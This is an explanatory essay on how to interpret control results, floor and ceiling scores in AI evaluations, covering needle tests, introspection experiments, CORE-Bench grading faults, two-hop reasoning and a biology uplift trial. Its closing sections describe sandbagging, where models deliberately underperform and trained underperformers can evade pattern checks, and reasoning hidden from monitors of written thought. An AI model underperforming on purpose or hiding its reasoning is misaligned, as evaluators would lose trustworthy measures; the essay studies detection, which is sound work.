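In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of 512 attempts. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. If one session's attempts are treated as independent, the standard error is 1.75 points. Because most tasks gave the same result every time, the expected variation between reruns was only 1.0 point. For a wider population of tasks, Milletarì and Kundu's formula gives about 3.0 points, assuming that the 128 tasks are a random sample. The conventional figure of 1.75 points is therefore too large for estimating variation between reruns and too small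 for generalizing to other tasks.

*GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of simple video games, reports a zero result for the game BoulderDash. Each model made five attempts at each of five levels and won none of the 25. The paper gives an upper limit of 13%, using a slightly different formula from the one above. This limit is sound for a model's average win rate over these five levels, even if some are harder than others. For new levels, the relevant sample is five levels rather than 25 attempts. Even if a model could reliably win 45% of all possible levels, five levels picked at random would have a 5% chance of all being ones it can't win.

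### Controls that need no interval

The 3.3% limit doesn't apply when a do-nothing agent is run on all 89 tasks of a benchmark and the agent, grader and environment behave identically every time. No task is left unchecked and another run would give the same result, so 0 of 89 is a complete count for those tasks. It covers only this one wrong answer, though, and the grader might still accept others.

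An interval is appropriate when the control's results depend on chance, as with a random guesser or a judging model whose verdicts vary. It is also appropriate if the 89 tasks are a sample from a larger set and the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about the rest. Repeated runs can show whether a control's results are stable.

The database fault that Chen found in the τ-bench setup affected many attempts at once, so the grading errors weren't independent. The usual 95% interval for the recorded success rate is about ±0.7 points, but the correction lowered that rate by about 29 points. Running more attempts with the same fault would have narrowed the interval without correcting the rate.

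Control runs that share a grader aren't independent. If one script grades all 89 tasks and passes everything, a single do-nothing run reveals the fault and the other 88 add no information. But if each task has its own test script, any one of them could be faulty, and the evaluator needs all 89 runs to check them.

### How strongly a result supports a claim

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by comparing how probable a result is if a claim is true and if it is false:

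likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

Multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it. With the error rates used earlier, the ratio for a pass is s/b = 0.90/0.10 = 9. For the stronger model, a pass raises the odds that the attempt is correct from 5:3 to 15:1. For the weaker model, it raises them from 1:39 to only 9:39, so a pass is still more likely to be false than real.

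Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply the ratio to AI systems that reconstruct what a person saw from recordings of brain activity. These systems use image generators, which make almost any output look realistic. In the paper's illustration, the probability of looking realistic is 0.95 for a genuine reconstruction and 0.90 for one that comes almost entirely from the generator. The ratio is about 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that the picture came from the brain data.

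A forced choice is a much better test. A judge sees only the reconstruction and picks which of 100 candidate images the person saw. A genuine reconstruction leads to the right choice with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.01, which gives a ratio of 90. If the odds start even, the realistic picture raises the probability that the reconstruction is genuine to 51%, while the correct choice raises it to 99%.

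The 0.01 holds only if a spurious reconstruction does no better than chance, which has to be checked with a control. In a reanalysis that Kamitani and Shirakawa describe, reconstructions scored about 75% on two-way choices, where chance is 50%. But the test compared the image features that the reconstruction method was built to match. Comparing pixels instead gave a result near chance.

The ratio also measures how strongly a clean control result counts as evidence that a fault is absent. If a check never raises a false alarm and detects a certain fault with probability d, a clean result is 1/(1 − d) times as likely when that fault is absent as when it is present. KernelBench's official check missed 8.7% of the planted arithmetic faults and 78.6% of the precision faults, so a pass has a ratio of about 11 against an arithmetic fault but only 1.3 against a precision fault.

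Kamitani and Shirakawa insist that a control go through the whole analysis, including any rule for selecting results. Suppose researchers try 20 independent analyses of the forced-choice test and report the best. The chance that a spurious reconstruction succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Even if a genuine reconstruction always succeeds, the ratio of genuine to spurious success rates falls from 90 to 5.5. If researchers ran the control through only one analysis, they would still estimate the spurious success rate at 1%.

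The same applies when an evaluator tries 20 prompts on GPQA Diamond and reports a model's best score. Random guessing averages 25% in a single run, but the best of 20 independent runs averages about 31%, so that is the fairer baseline for the model's best score.

Retries can also raise the score of a model that can't do any of the tasks. If each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing and the model gets ten attempts per task, it will pass 65% of the tasks at least once. If the false passes instead come from 10% of tasks where the grader passes everything, the score stays at 10%. A control with one attempt per task would average 10% in both cases, so the evaluator has to give the control ten attempts per task as well.

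## When a near-perfect control score is mistaken for capability

A control condition can also be an easier version of the task. The evaluator removes the difficult part, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the same model. In the orders.csv task, the difficult part is finding the wrong total and working out the right one. The instructions for the easier version tell the model to change the total in the second row to 10. The model still has to read the instructions, use both tools and save the file in a form the test script accepts. If it passes nearly every time, those steps work, and its failures on the original task probably come from the part the evaluator removed. This control would also expose the broken write tool.

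A score of 98% on the easier version is a good sign that the test works, but it is almost no evidence that the model can find the error or do the arithmetic.

### Why the control score has to be near-perfect

Let q be the rate at which the supporting steps succeed and t the rate at which the target step succeeds. An attempt passes only if both succeed. If they are independent:

score = q·t, so t = score / q

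The control score estimates q. Suppose a model scores 0.20 on the original task. If it scores 0.98 on the control, t is about 0.20, so the model usually fails at the difficult step. If it scores 0.40 on the control, t is 0.50, so the model can do the difficult step half the time, and many of its failures come from the tools or the formatting.

Independence fails when the same tasks are hard in both respects. A very large file, for example, may overwhelm the read tool and also contain errors that are harder to find. But even without independence, t has limits. It can't be lower than the score, because every pass includes a successful target step. It is highest if the target step would have succeeded in every attempt where a supporting step failed:

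score ≤ t ≤ score + (1 − q)

| Control score (q) | t if the steps are independent | Lowest possible t | Highest possible t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With a near-perfect control, the independence assumption hardly matters. With a control score of 0.40, almost everything depends on it.

A near-perfect control can still mislead if its supporting steps are fewer or easier than those in the original task. Suppose each tool call works 99% of the time, the control takes 3 calls and the original task takes 60. The control scores 97%, but all 60 calls succeed in only 55% of attempts at the original task. If the original task's score is 0.20, then t, the success rate when every call works, is about 0.37, whereas dividing by the control score gives 0.21. The evaluator can avoid this error by making the control as long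 as the original task, with the same number of files to read and edit but with the answers supplied.

The formula also assumes that a model can't pass without performing the target step. Guessing, leaked answers and lenient graders break that assumption. Experiments on two-hop reasoning, in which a model has to combine two facts, rely on the same kind of control.

### Finding a needle in a long text

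The needle-in-a-haystack test is the best-known control task that people have mistaken for a measure of capability. The evaluator hides a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model about it. The test became popular as developers enlarged their models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *AI-native Memory* (2024) notes that developers of long-context models commonly used it to demonstrate retrieval, and in 2024 some of them publicized scores above 99%. According to Chroma's *Context Rot*, people often took such scores to mean that models perform equally well on all long-context tasks. Chroma sells a database for retrieving documents, so it has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

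In the usual needle test, the question repeats words from the needle, so the model can find the sentence by matching words. A 2025 benchmark called NoLiMa ("No Literal Matching") removes this overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. The question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Asking who lives next to the Semper Opera House would be a matched control, because the text, needle and answer would stay the same.

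RULER, a 2024 benchmark, made the test harder in other ways, for example by requiring models to find the most frequent words in the whole text. *AI-native Memory* summarizes RULER's results as effective context lengths, the greatest length at which each model still beats a strong baseline. GPT-4 had a claimed length of 128,000 tokens and an effective length of 64,000. ChatGLM had the same claimed length, but its effective length was only 4,000.

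Those models are now old, but small open models still do poorly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports their accuracy at several text lengths, along with results on an ordinary question-answering task:

| Model and task | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
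| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

On NoLiMa, the drop from the 4K control to 32K is a poor measure of the effect of length, because Qwen2.5-7B already fails most questions at 4K. Given the limits above, it could be coping with the longer text anywhere from about 17% to 80% of the time. On the question-answering task, where the 4K score is much higher, the limits are 77% and 91%. The low 4K scores on NoLiMa also show that length isn't the only difficulty. The paper's method, which adjusts how a model handles word positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's 4K score on NoLiMa to 56.5%, so the model evidently knew more of the connections than its original score indicated.

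Researchers disagree about which step fails in long texts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that models must cite the needle as well as answer, which separates finding the evidence from using it. As its title states, it attributes the failure to retrieval. But *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs hurt performance even when the model retrieves everything it needs. If that is right, a model can get a perfect needle score and still use the same text poorly.

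The strongest models of 2026 pass much harder needle tests than the strongest models of 2024 did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, includes results on MRCR, a test that uses a long conversation in which a user requests poems, essays and other pieces. The model has to reproduce the reply to one request. In the eight-needle version, it has to pick the right reply from eight similar ones. Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing."

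That may be right for retrieval, but evidence from slightly older models suggests caution about other long-context tasks. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on lists of words about 128,000 tokens long. One task is to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. A harder version adds eight decoys, each with a single pair of words out of order. The leading models did well on several of the easy versions, but accuracy generally fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

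The two most closely matched tasks in the benchmark differ only in the question. In the first, the model has to find one run of words that meets certain conditions, and in the second, it has to find all such runs. The list contains only one, so the correct answer is the same, but in the second task the model also has to rule out every other run. Most models were much less accurate on the second task, although Opus was more accurate. The 16,000-token limit on answers may have cut some searches short. Jain and Velingker didn't test Astra, which may do better.

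### Reporting an injected thought

Anthropic's 2025 experiments on introspection, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), also have a clean control. They test whether a model can report on its own internal state. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it responded to a prompt about a word such as "dust". He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represents the concept. Next, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

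In 100 trials without an injected concept, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one. When there was an injected concept, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed it and named it correctly in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

The clean control result rules out a model that reports a detection on every trial. But a program that always answered no would also get a perfect control score, so the evidence for introspection has to come from the injected trials. In those trials, the injection itself might bias the model toward answering yes. Running more trials without an injection can't reveal this bias, because the injection causes it.

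Lindsey tested whether injections make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes in general by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. Its yes answers didn't increase, which is good evidence against a general bias toward yes in that model. But when Lindsey asked a vaguer question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, though only 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

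In a smaller model, the push toward yes explains the whole effect. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) measured how far injections shifted Llama-3.1-8B's preference for "Yes" over "No", both on the question about injected thoughts and on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were practically equal, with an average difference indistinguishable from zero. They then asked models which of several sentences contained the injection, a question on which a preference for yes can't help. Averaged over all settings, the 8B model chose correctly from ten sentences 16.8% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

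Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither made a false claim in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), and injections rarely changed their answers to plain factual questions. Lederman and Mahowald then asked Qwen about false statements using the original question's format, including the announcement that half the trials would be real. At one setting, the injected model claimed in 29% of trials that it could feel hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, which it never did without an injection.

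The injections therefore made Qwen more willing to accept strange claims in this format, a bias that the factual questions had not revealed. Qwen still reported injected thoughts more often than it accepted the false claims at the same settings, and Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as evidence of real detection. The detection seems crude, since 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses about the concept were "apple".

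*Latent Introspection* (2026) suggests why factual questions can fail to reveal a bias. In its experiments, injections changed the probability of a yes by less than 0.2% on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8% on questions that the model often gets wrong. The largest change on the introspection question was 39.1%, although in several conditions the probability changed more on the questions that the model often gets wrong. A moderate injection won't change an answer that the model is almost certain of, so a question with an obvious answer is an insensitive control. A better control question would leave the model about as uncertain as the question under study does.

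A control can also differ from the original in unintended ways. Lederman and Mahowald asked models with an injected thought whether *another* model had received one. At some layers, the models said yes less often than they did about themselves, and an earlier version of the paper treated this as evidence that they had direct access to their own states. But the prompt about the other model was also longer. When the researchers asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, it also said yes less often, and they lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

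Another explanation is possible even if there is no bias toward yes. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that "my activations were changed" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials of Lindsey's design. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's result, with very few false claims in normal trials, but they often labeled the new trials as injections. Both still failed to distinguish the two reliably even when offered a third answer, manipulation through the text. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, so neither this explanation nor a bias specific to the question's format has been ruled out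 for Opus 4.1.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) combined several of these controls and found no ability to detect changes in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. The controls included runs with no changes, runs with random changes intended to be equally disruptive, and a separate comparison that used only the model's visible output. A model trained to report such changes correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, so the test could have detected the ability. The random changes properly matched the disruption for only one of the eight models, but this matters less for a negative result because they are meant to rule out a false positive. The tested models are small, so the result doesn't contradict Lindsey's.

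### What a near-perfect control supports

A near-perfect score on a matched control helps explain the difference between the two conditions. If a model passes 98 of 100 control tasks and 20 of 100 original tasks, the gap is 78 points with a standard error of about 4, and the element removed to make the control is the likely cause. This assumes that the control tasks are as long as the originals and differ only in that element. It also assumes that the model passed them by solving them, since some programs get near-perfect scores without solving any tasks.

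Only the original task tests the target ability. The control score doesn't measure that ability or predict performance on harder versions or in other settings, such as a different agent scaffold. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* treats stability across settings as a separate question that requires running the same system under several conditions chosen in advance.

Still, a control task can measure a real but modest ability. Finding one sentence in hundreds of pages is useful to a lawyer looking for a clause, and other tasks depend on it. Lindsey's control also showed a real difference between models. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened, as did models without any such later training, while other models reliably answered no. The mistake is to describe the result too broadly.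 A 99% needle score supports the claim that a model can find a sentence that shares words with the question. Claiming that it understands long documents requires evidence from tasks like those in NoLiMa and RULER.

### Test suites that should stay near 100%

Some evaluations are meant to produce near-perfect scores. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression evaluations, which check that an agent can still handle the tasks it handled before. Once an agent passes nearly all the tasks in a capability evaluation, developers can keep running those tasks as a regression suite.

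A regression suite detects faults well because scores near the ceiling vary little by chance. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error is 1 point at a pass rate of 99% and 5 points at 50%. If the true pass rate is 99%, a score of 94% or lower occurs by chance about once in 2,000 runs. If the true rate is 50%, a score of 45% or lower occurs in about 18% of runs, so a 5-point drop could easily be noise.

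A drop in score shows that something changed but doesn't identify the cause. The evaluator can rerun the reference solutions, and if they fail too, the problem is probably in the container or the grader. Many failures at once may also have a single cause, such as too little memory.

The same suite can't rank strong systems. Scores of 99% and 98% differ by one task in 100, which could easily be chance. A much larger suite could separate the systems, but it would mainly show which one makes fewer slips on easy work. Anthropic says the code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's existing tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer and more complex tasks.

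Comparisons are even less fair if developers choose the tasks by what their current system passed. Suppose two systems each have a 70% chance of passing each of 200 tasks. The first passes about 140, and the developers keep only those. On the tasks they kept, the first system has a recorded score of 100% and the second will score about 70%, although the first would also score about 70% if it ran again. To compare the two systems, the developers need tasks that they chose without looking at either system's results and that are hard enough for both to fail some.

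## What a model's score at the floor shows

When a model fails every task, the evaluator has to find out whether a success would have been recorded. A grader that rejects everything, a broken tool, unclear instructions, poor elicitation and a real lack of ability can all produce a score of zero. Evaluators can check for and rule out most of these explanations, but the order matters because some faults make later checks useless. For example, giving the model ten more attempts per task can't raise its score if the grader rejects every answer.

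### The order of the checks

Suppose a model has scored zero on 100 tasks like the orders.csv task. The evaluator can work through these steps:

1. Read the transcripts of failed attempts. A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. If the model worked out the right total and sent it to the write tool, its arithmetic isn't the problem.
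2. Rerun the reference solution on the failed tasks, in the same containers and with the same grader.
3. Put a system that can already do such tasks through the same setup. This can be a stronger model, or a person who has only the model's tools.
4. Test the supporting steps alone, with a matched control that supplies the difficult part.
5. Increase elicitation with better prompts, a different scaffold, more time, more attempts and, where possible, further training.
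6. Consider whether the model is underperforming deliberately.
7. If the score is still zero, use the zero-success formula to state the highest success rate that the result leaves open.

If a check finds a fault, the evaluator fixes it and runs the model again. Attempts that could never have passed don't count toward the upper limit.

Reading transcripts is the first step because a few are often enough to reveal a common fault. If one fault caused 20% of the failures, ten transcripts chosen at random from the failed attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one example of it. Anthropic advises that failures should seem fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. Transcripts help less in tests that allow only a one-word answer, since they contain little else.

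### When a zero means that the task is broken

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic judges that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts (100, for example), the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable agent.

Anthropic offers no count to support this, and its advice is for teams that test their own agents, often with simple tasks drawn from real failures. A good agent should manage most of those. Whether the rule holds elsewhere depends on how hard the sound tasks are. Let B be the share of tasks that are broken and h the share of sound tasks that the model never passes. If broken tasks always produce a zero:

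share of zero-score tasks that are broken = B / (B + (1 − B)·h)

Suppose 5% of tasks are broken. If the model fails every attempt at 2% of the sound tasks, 72% of its zeros come from broken tasks, and Anthropic's rule is right. If the benchmark is so hard that the model fails every attempt at 40% of the sound tasks, only 12% of its zeros come from broken ones. As models improve, the share of sound tasks they never pass falls, so a benchmark can move from the second case to the first. OpenAI's audit, which found many faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, came late in that benchmark's life.

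Anthropic also describes several faulty tasks that METR found in its own benchmark. METR is a research nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. The instructions for these tasks told agents to optimize until they reached a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. If the target is 90, a model that stops at exactly 90 as instructed fails, while one that ignores the target and reaches 93 passes. Claude was among the models that lost credit for following the instructions.

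Several of the checks could miss this fault. The reference solution passes if its author aimed well above the target. A stronger model that overshoots also passes, which would seem to confirm that the failing model is less capable. The transcripts would reveal the problem, because they show a model reaching the target and stopping. An extra positive control, a submission that scores exactly 90, would also reveal it.

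### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

In its first result on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored well above the floor but got no credit on 26 of the 45 tasks. Most of those failures were not due to a lack of ability.

Anthropic's account of the case puts the grading faults first. The team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard published its own account in December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which separates the causes:

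| Setup for Claude Opus 4.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold | 42% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold | 78% |
| Claude Code, after corrections to nine tasks | 95% |

The change of scaffold accounts for 36 of the 53 points, so about two-thirds of the gain came from better elicitation.

The remaining 17 points came from problems with the tasks and the grader. When the team built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval based on the three results. This allowed for rounding and random variation. But if all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other tasks had instructions with more than one reasonable interpretation. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight such tasks by hand and accepted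 them all. It removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloads data from a web address that no longer works.

Rerunning the reference code would have exposed the dead link but probably not the rounding fault, because the same code on the same machine gives the same number again. Detecting that fault requires a correct answer from another source, and few agents could supply one until late 2025. The best score was about 20% when the team built the benchmark, and *CORE-Bench is solved* reports that many of the grading errors became apparent only once agents were good enough to solve the tasks in unexpected ways.

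A run with a capable older model would also have given false reassurance about the scaffold:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 held the record with CORE-Agent and did worse with Claude Code, so an evaluator who tested the setup with that model would have concluded that CORE-Agent was the better scaffold. The sign of a problem was that the newer Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4.1. The team isn't sure why the scaffolds affected the two models differently. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a single run for each of these results, and with 45 tasks the standard error of a score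 is about 7 points. The 9-point difference between scaffolds for Opus 4.1 could therefore be chance, but the 36-point difference for Opus 4.5 is far too large for that.

The 95% may be too high, because the team describes reviewing Opus 4.5's failures but not its passes, and a review of failures alone can only raise a score. The leaderboard also gives a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5. Comparing that 95% with Sonnet 4.5's 62% would be unfair, because the same grading faults may have lowered Sonnet 4.5's score too.

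### Two facts that a model knows but can't combine

CORE-Bench failed its controls on close inspection. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes a harder case, in which the controls were excellent and the score was at chance, but a general claim of inability would still have been wrong.

The question was whether a language model can combine two facts without writing down the step between them. For example, a model might know that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, it has to work out that the spouse is Hay and then recall where Hay was born. The answer matters for safety because developers hope to supervise models by reading their written reasoning. If models can't take even two steps without writing them down, they would have to write out any complicated plan.

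Real facts make poor test material because a model may have seen the combined answer in its training data. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 sets of a person, a spouse and a birth city. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on all the single facts. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the combined question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They left the combined questions for the other 243 sets out of training and used them as the test.

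The design has two positive controls. Asking for the single facts checks that the models learned them, and recall was perfect. Letting the models reason in writing checks that they understand the combined question, and they did well, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. When the models had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance.

Accuracy can hide partial knowledge, because a model gets no credit for slightly raising the probability of the right answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. For the two models where they could measure it, the loss was nearly the same on correct answers as on randomly shuffled ones, so the models showed no sign of partial knowledge. In a related experiment, where each document also contained facts about ten other sets, Llama's accuracy fell to chance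 but its loss stayed better than chance, so the loss is worth measuring whenever a score is at chance.

They then tried two ways to elicit the ability in Llama, and neither helped. A model processes text in a series of layers, and it can use the first fact to look up the second only if it finds the first in an earlier layer. In one experiment, they trained different layers on different facts to force this order. In the other, they added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally before it answered.

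An evaluator could easily have stopped there and reported that language models can't combine facts silently. Balesni and colleagues instead changed where the facts came from:

| Source of the two facts | Combined question, answered immediately |
|---|---|
| Both invented, taught in separate documents | chance |
| Both invented, taught in the same document | above chance |
| Both invented, supplied in the prompt | above chance |
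| One invented, one real | about 20%, well above chance |

In the last experiment, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that person's favorite language. The model could already recall who created Scala. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it could recall both facts for roughly 64% of the questions. Dividing its 20% accuracy on the two-step questions by 64% suggests that it combined the facts about 31% of the time when it could recall both. This estimate is rough because it assumes that recalling a fact and combining it with another are independent. But no shortcut links an invented person to the creator of Scala, so the result is good evidence that the model can take two steps silently.

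Balesni and colleagues can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. They warn that success on real facts can be spurious because the model memorized the answer, and that failure on invented facts can be spurious because the setup is unlike the way models normally learn. The controls correctly showed that the models knew the facts and understood the question, and the failure was real for facts taught in that way. But the controls couldn't show that facts taught in that way are representative of facts in general.

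Later models do much better. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asked recent models questions that combine real facts in unusual ways, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Memorization is harder to rule out with real facts, although few documents are likely to connect Tesla's age at death with the periodic table.

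### A floor that hides a difference between groups

When two groups score near the floor, the evaluation may not be able to distinguish them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial of whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in making a virus. For eight weeks, 153 participants worked on their own in a laboratory. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025.

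The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial had little chance of detecting an effect of AI, so its result does not show that AI had none. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and chose the number of participants to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying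 it by about two and a half.

The table shows how much the floor matters by comparing the trial results expected if AI doubled the odds of success on the core sequence and on the cell-growing task, where many more people succeeded.

| | Success without AI | Success if AI doubles the odds | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 12.3% | 6 points | 1.2 |
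| Growing cells | 55.3% | 71.2% | 16 points | 2.1 |

The number of people and the assumed effect are the same in both rows, but on the core sequence the effect is much harder to distinguish from chance.

Measures further from the floor did suggest a benefit. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, 13.5 points more than in the control group, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons aren't independent and the count is weaker evidence than it looks. Their statistical model of progress estimated an 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task. These analyses were partly exploratory, and they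 support a modest benefit at most.

The core sequence lacked what ICH calls assay sensitivity in drug trials. A third group with an experienced instructor would have tested this directly, as the established drug does in a three-arm trial. A larger pilot could have shown earlier that the tasks were too hard.

Elicitation was also limited. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models used are also now more than a year old.

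### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also score low because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can't detect this from the score alone, since a wrong answer gets no credit whether or not the model knows the right one. They therefore look for patterns in the mistakes.

Someone who scores far below chance on a multiple-choice test probably knows the answers and is avoiding them, because someone who didn't know them would score about as well as a guesser. This idea comes from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory loss.

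*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small models would score below chance when told to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama 3 8B, complied by favoring two options in the middle of the list, whether or not they were correct.

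Cacioli's study includes a positive control for the method. When told to give the least likely answer, two of the three models scored well below chance, one of them at 2.4%. The test can therefore detect a model that avoids correct answers, but the models didn't avoid them when simply told to do badly.

*Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes of a model trained to score lower with those of a naturally weaker one. On multiple-choice questions, up to 97% of the trained model's new errors fell on a single answer letter, while the weaker model spread its errors over all the letters. However, Gan and colleagues found that an adversary who knows about this check can evade it. When people sorted the mistakes by type, such as errors of method or comprehension, the two models looked the same.

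An odd pattern doesn't prove intent either. The compressed model that Malik and colleagues tested answered "A" to almost every MMLU question, although nobody had tried to make it fail. In the studies by Cacioli and by Gan and colleagues, people instructed or trained the models to underperform, so the results don't show that models do this on their own. Pattern checks can give an evaluator a reason to investigate, but a model that passes them may still be sandbagging. Further training on similar tasks is often more informative. If a small amount raises the score a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already, whatever the reason for its earlier failures.

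### Competence, performance and inability

These cases reflect a disagreement about when failure is evidence of inability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, applied a distinction from linguistics and psychology to AI. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker makes grammatical slips in a language they know well, so the slips are poor evidence that they don't know the grammar. Firestone argued that a machine's failures can also come from the conditions of the test, and that comparisons between people and machines should put both under similar constraints.

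CORE-Bench fits this description well. Opus 4.5 had the ability, but the scaffold and the grader hid it. The two-hop experiments fit too, although one constraint was deliberate. The researchers wanted to know what the models could do without written reasoning, so a success with written reasoning doesn't make the test unfair.

People can use the distinction between lacking an ability and failing to show it to excuse any failure. After any score of zero, someone can say that a better prompt would have worked, and no finite number of prompts can prove them wrong. An ability that nobody can bring out with realistic effort also matters little for practical decisions.

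A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one common form, the argument is that the system can't cause the harm in question because it can't do the tasks that the harm would require. This argument requires evidence that people who try hard, with resources at least equal to those of a likely attacker, can't get the model to succeed, but it doesn't require settling what the model is capable of in principle. Sustained failure under those conditions supports the argument, and the evidence is stronger when people have tried more varied methods.

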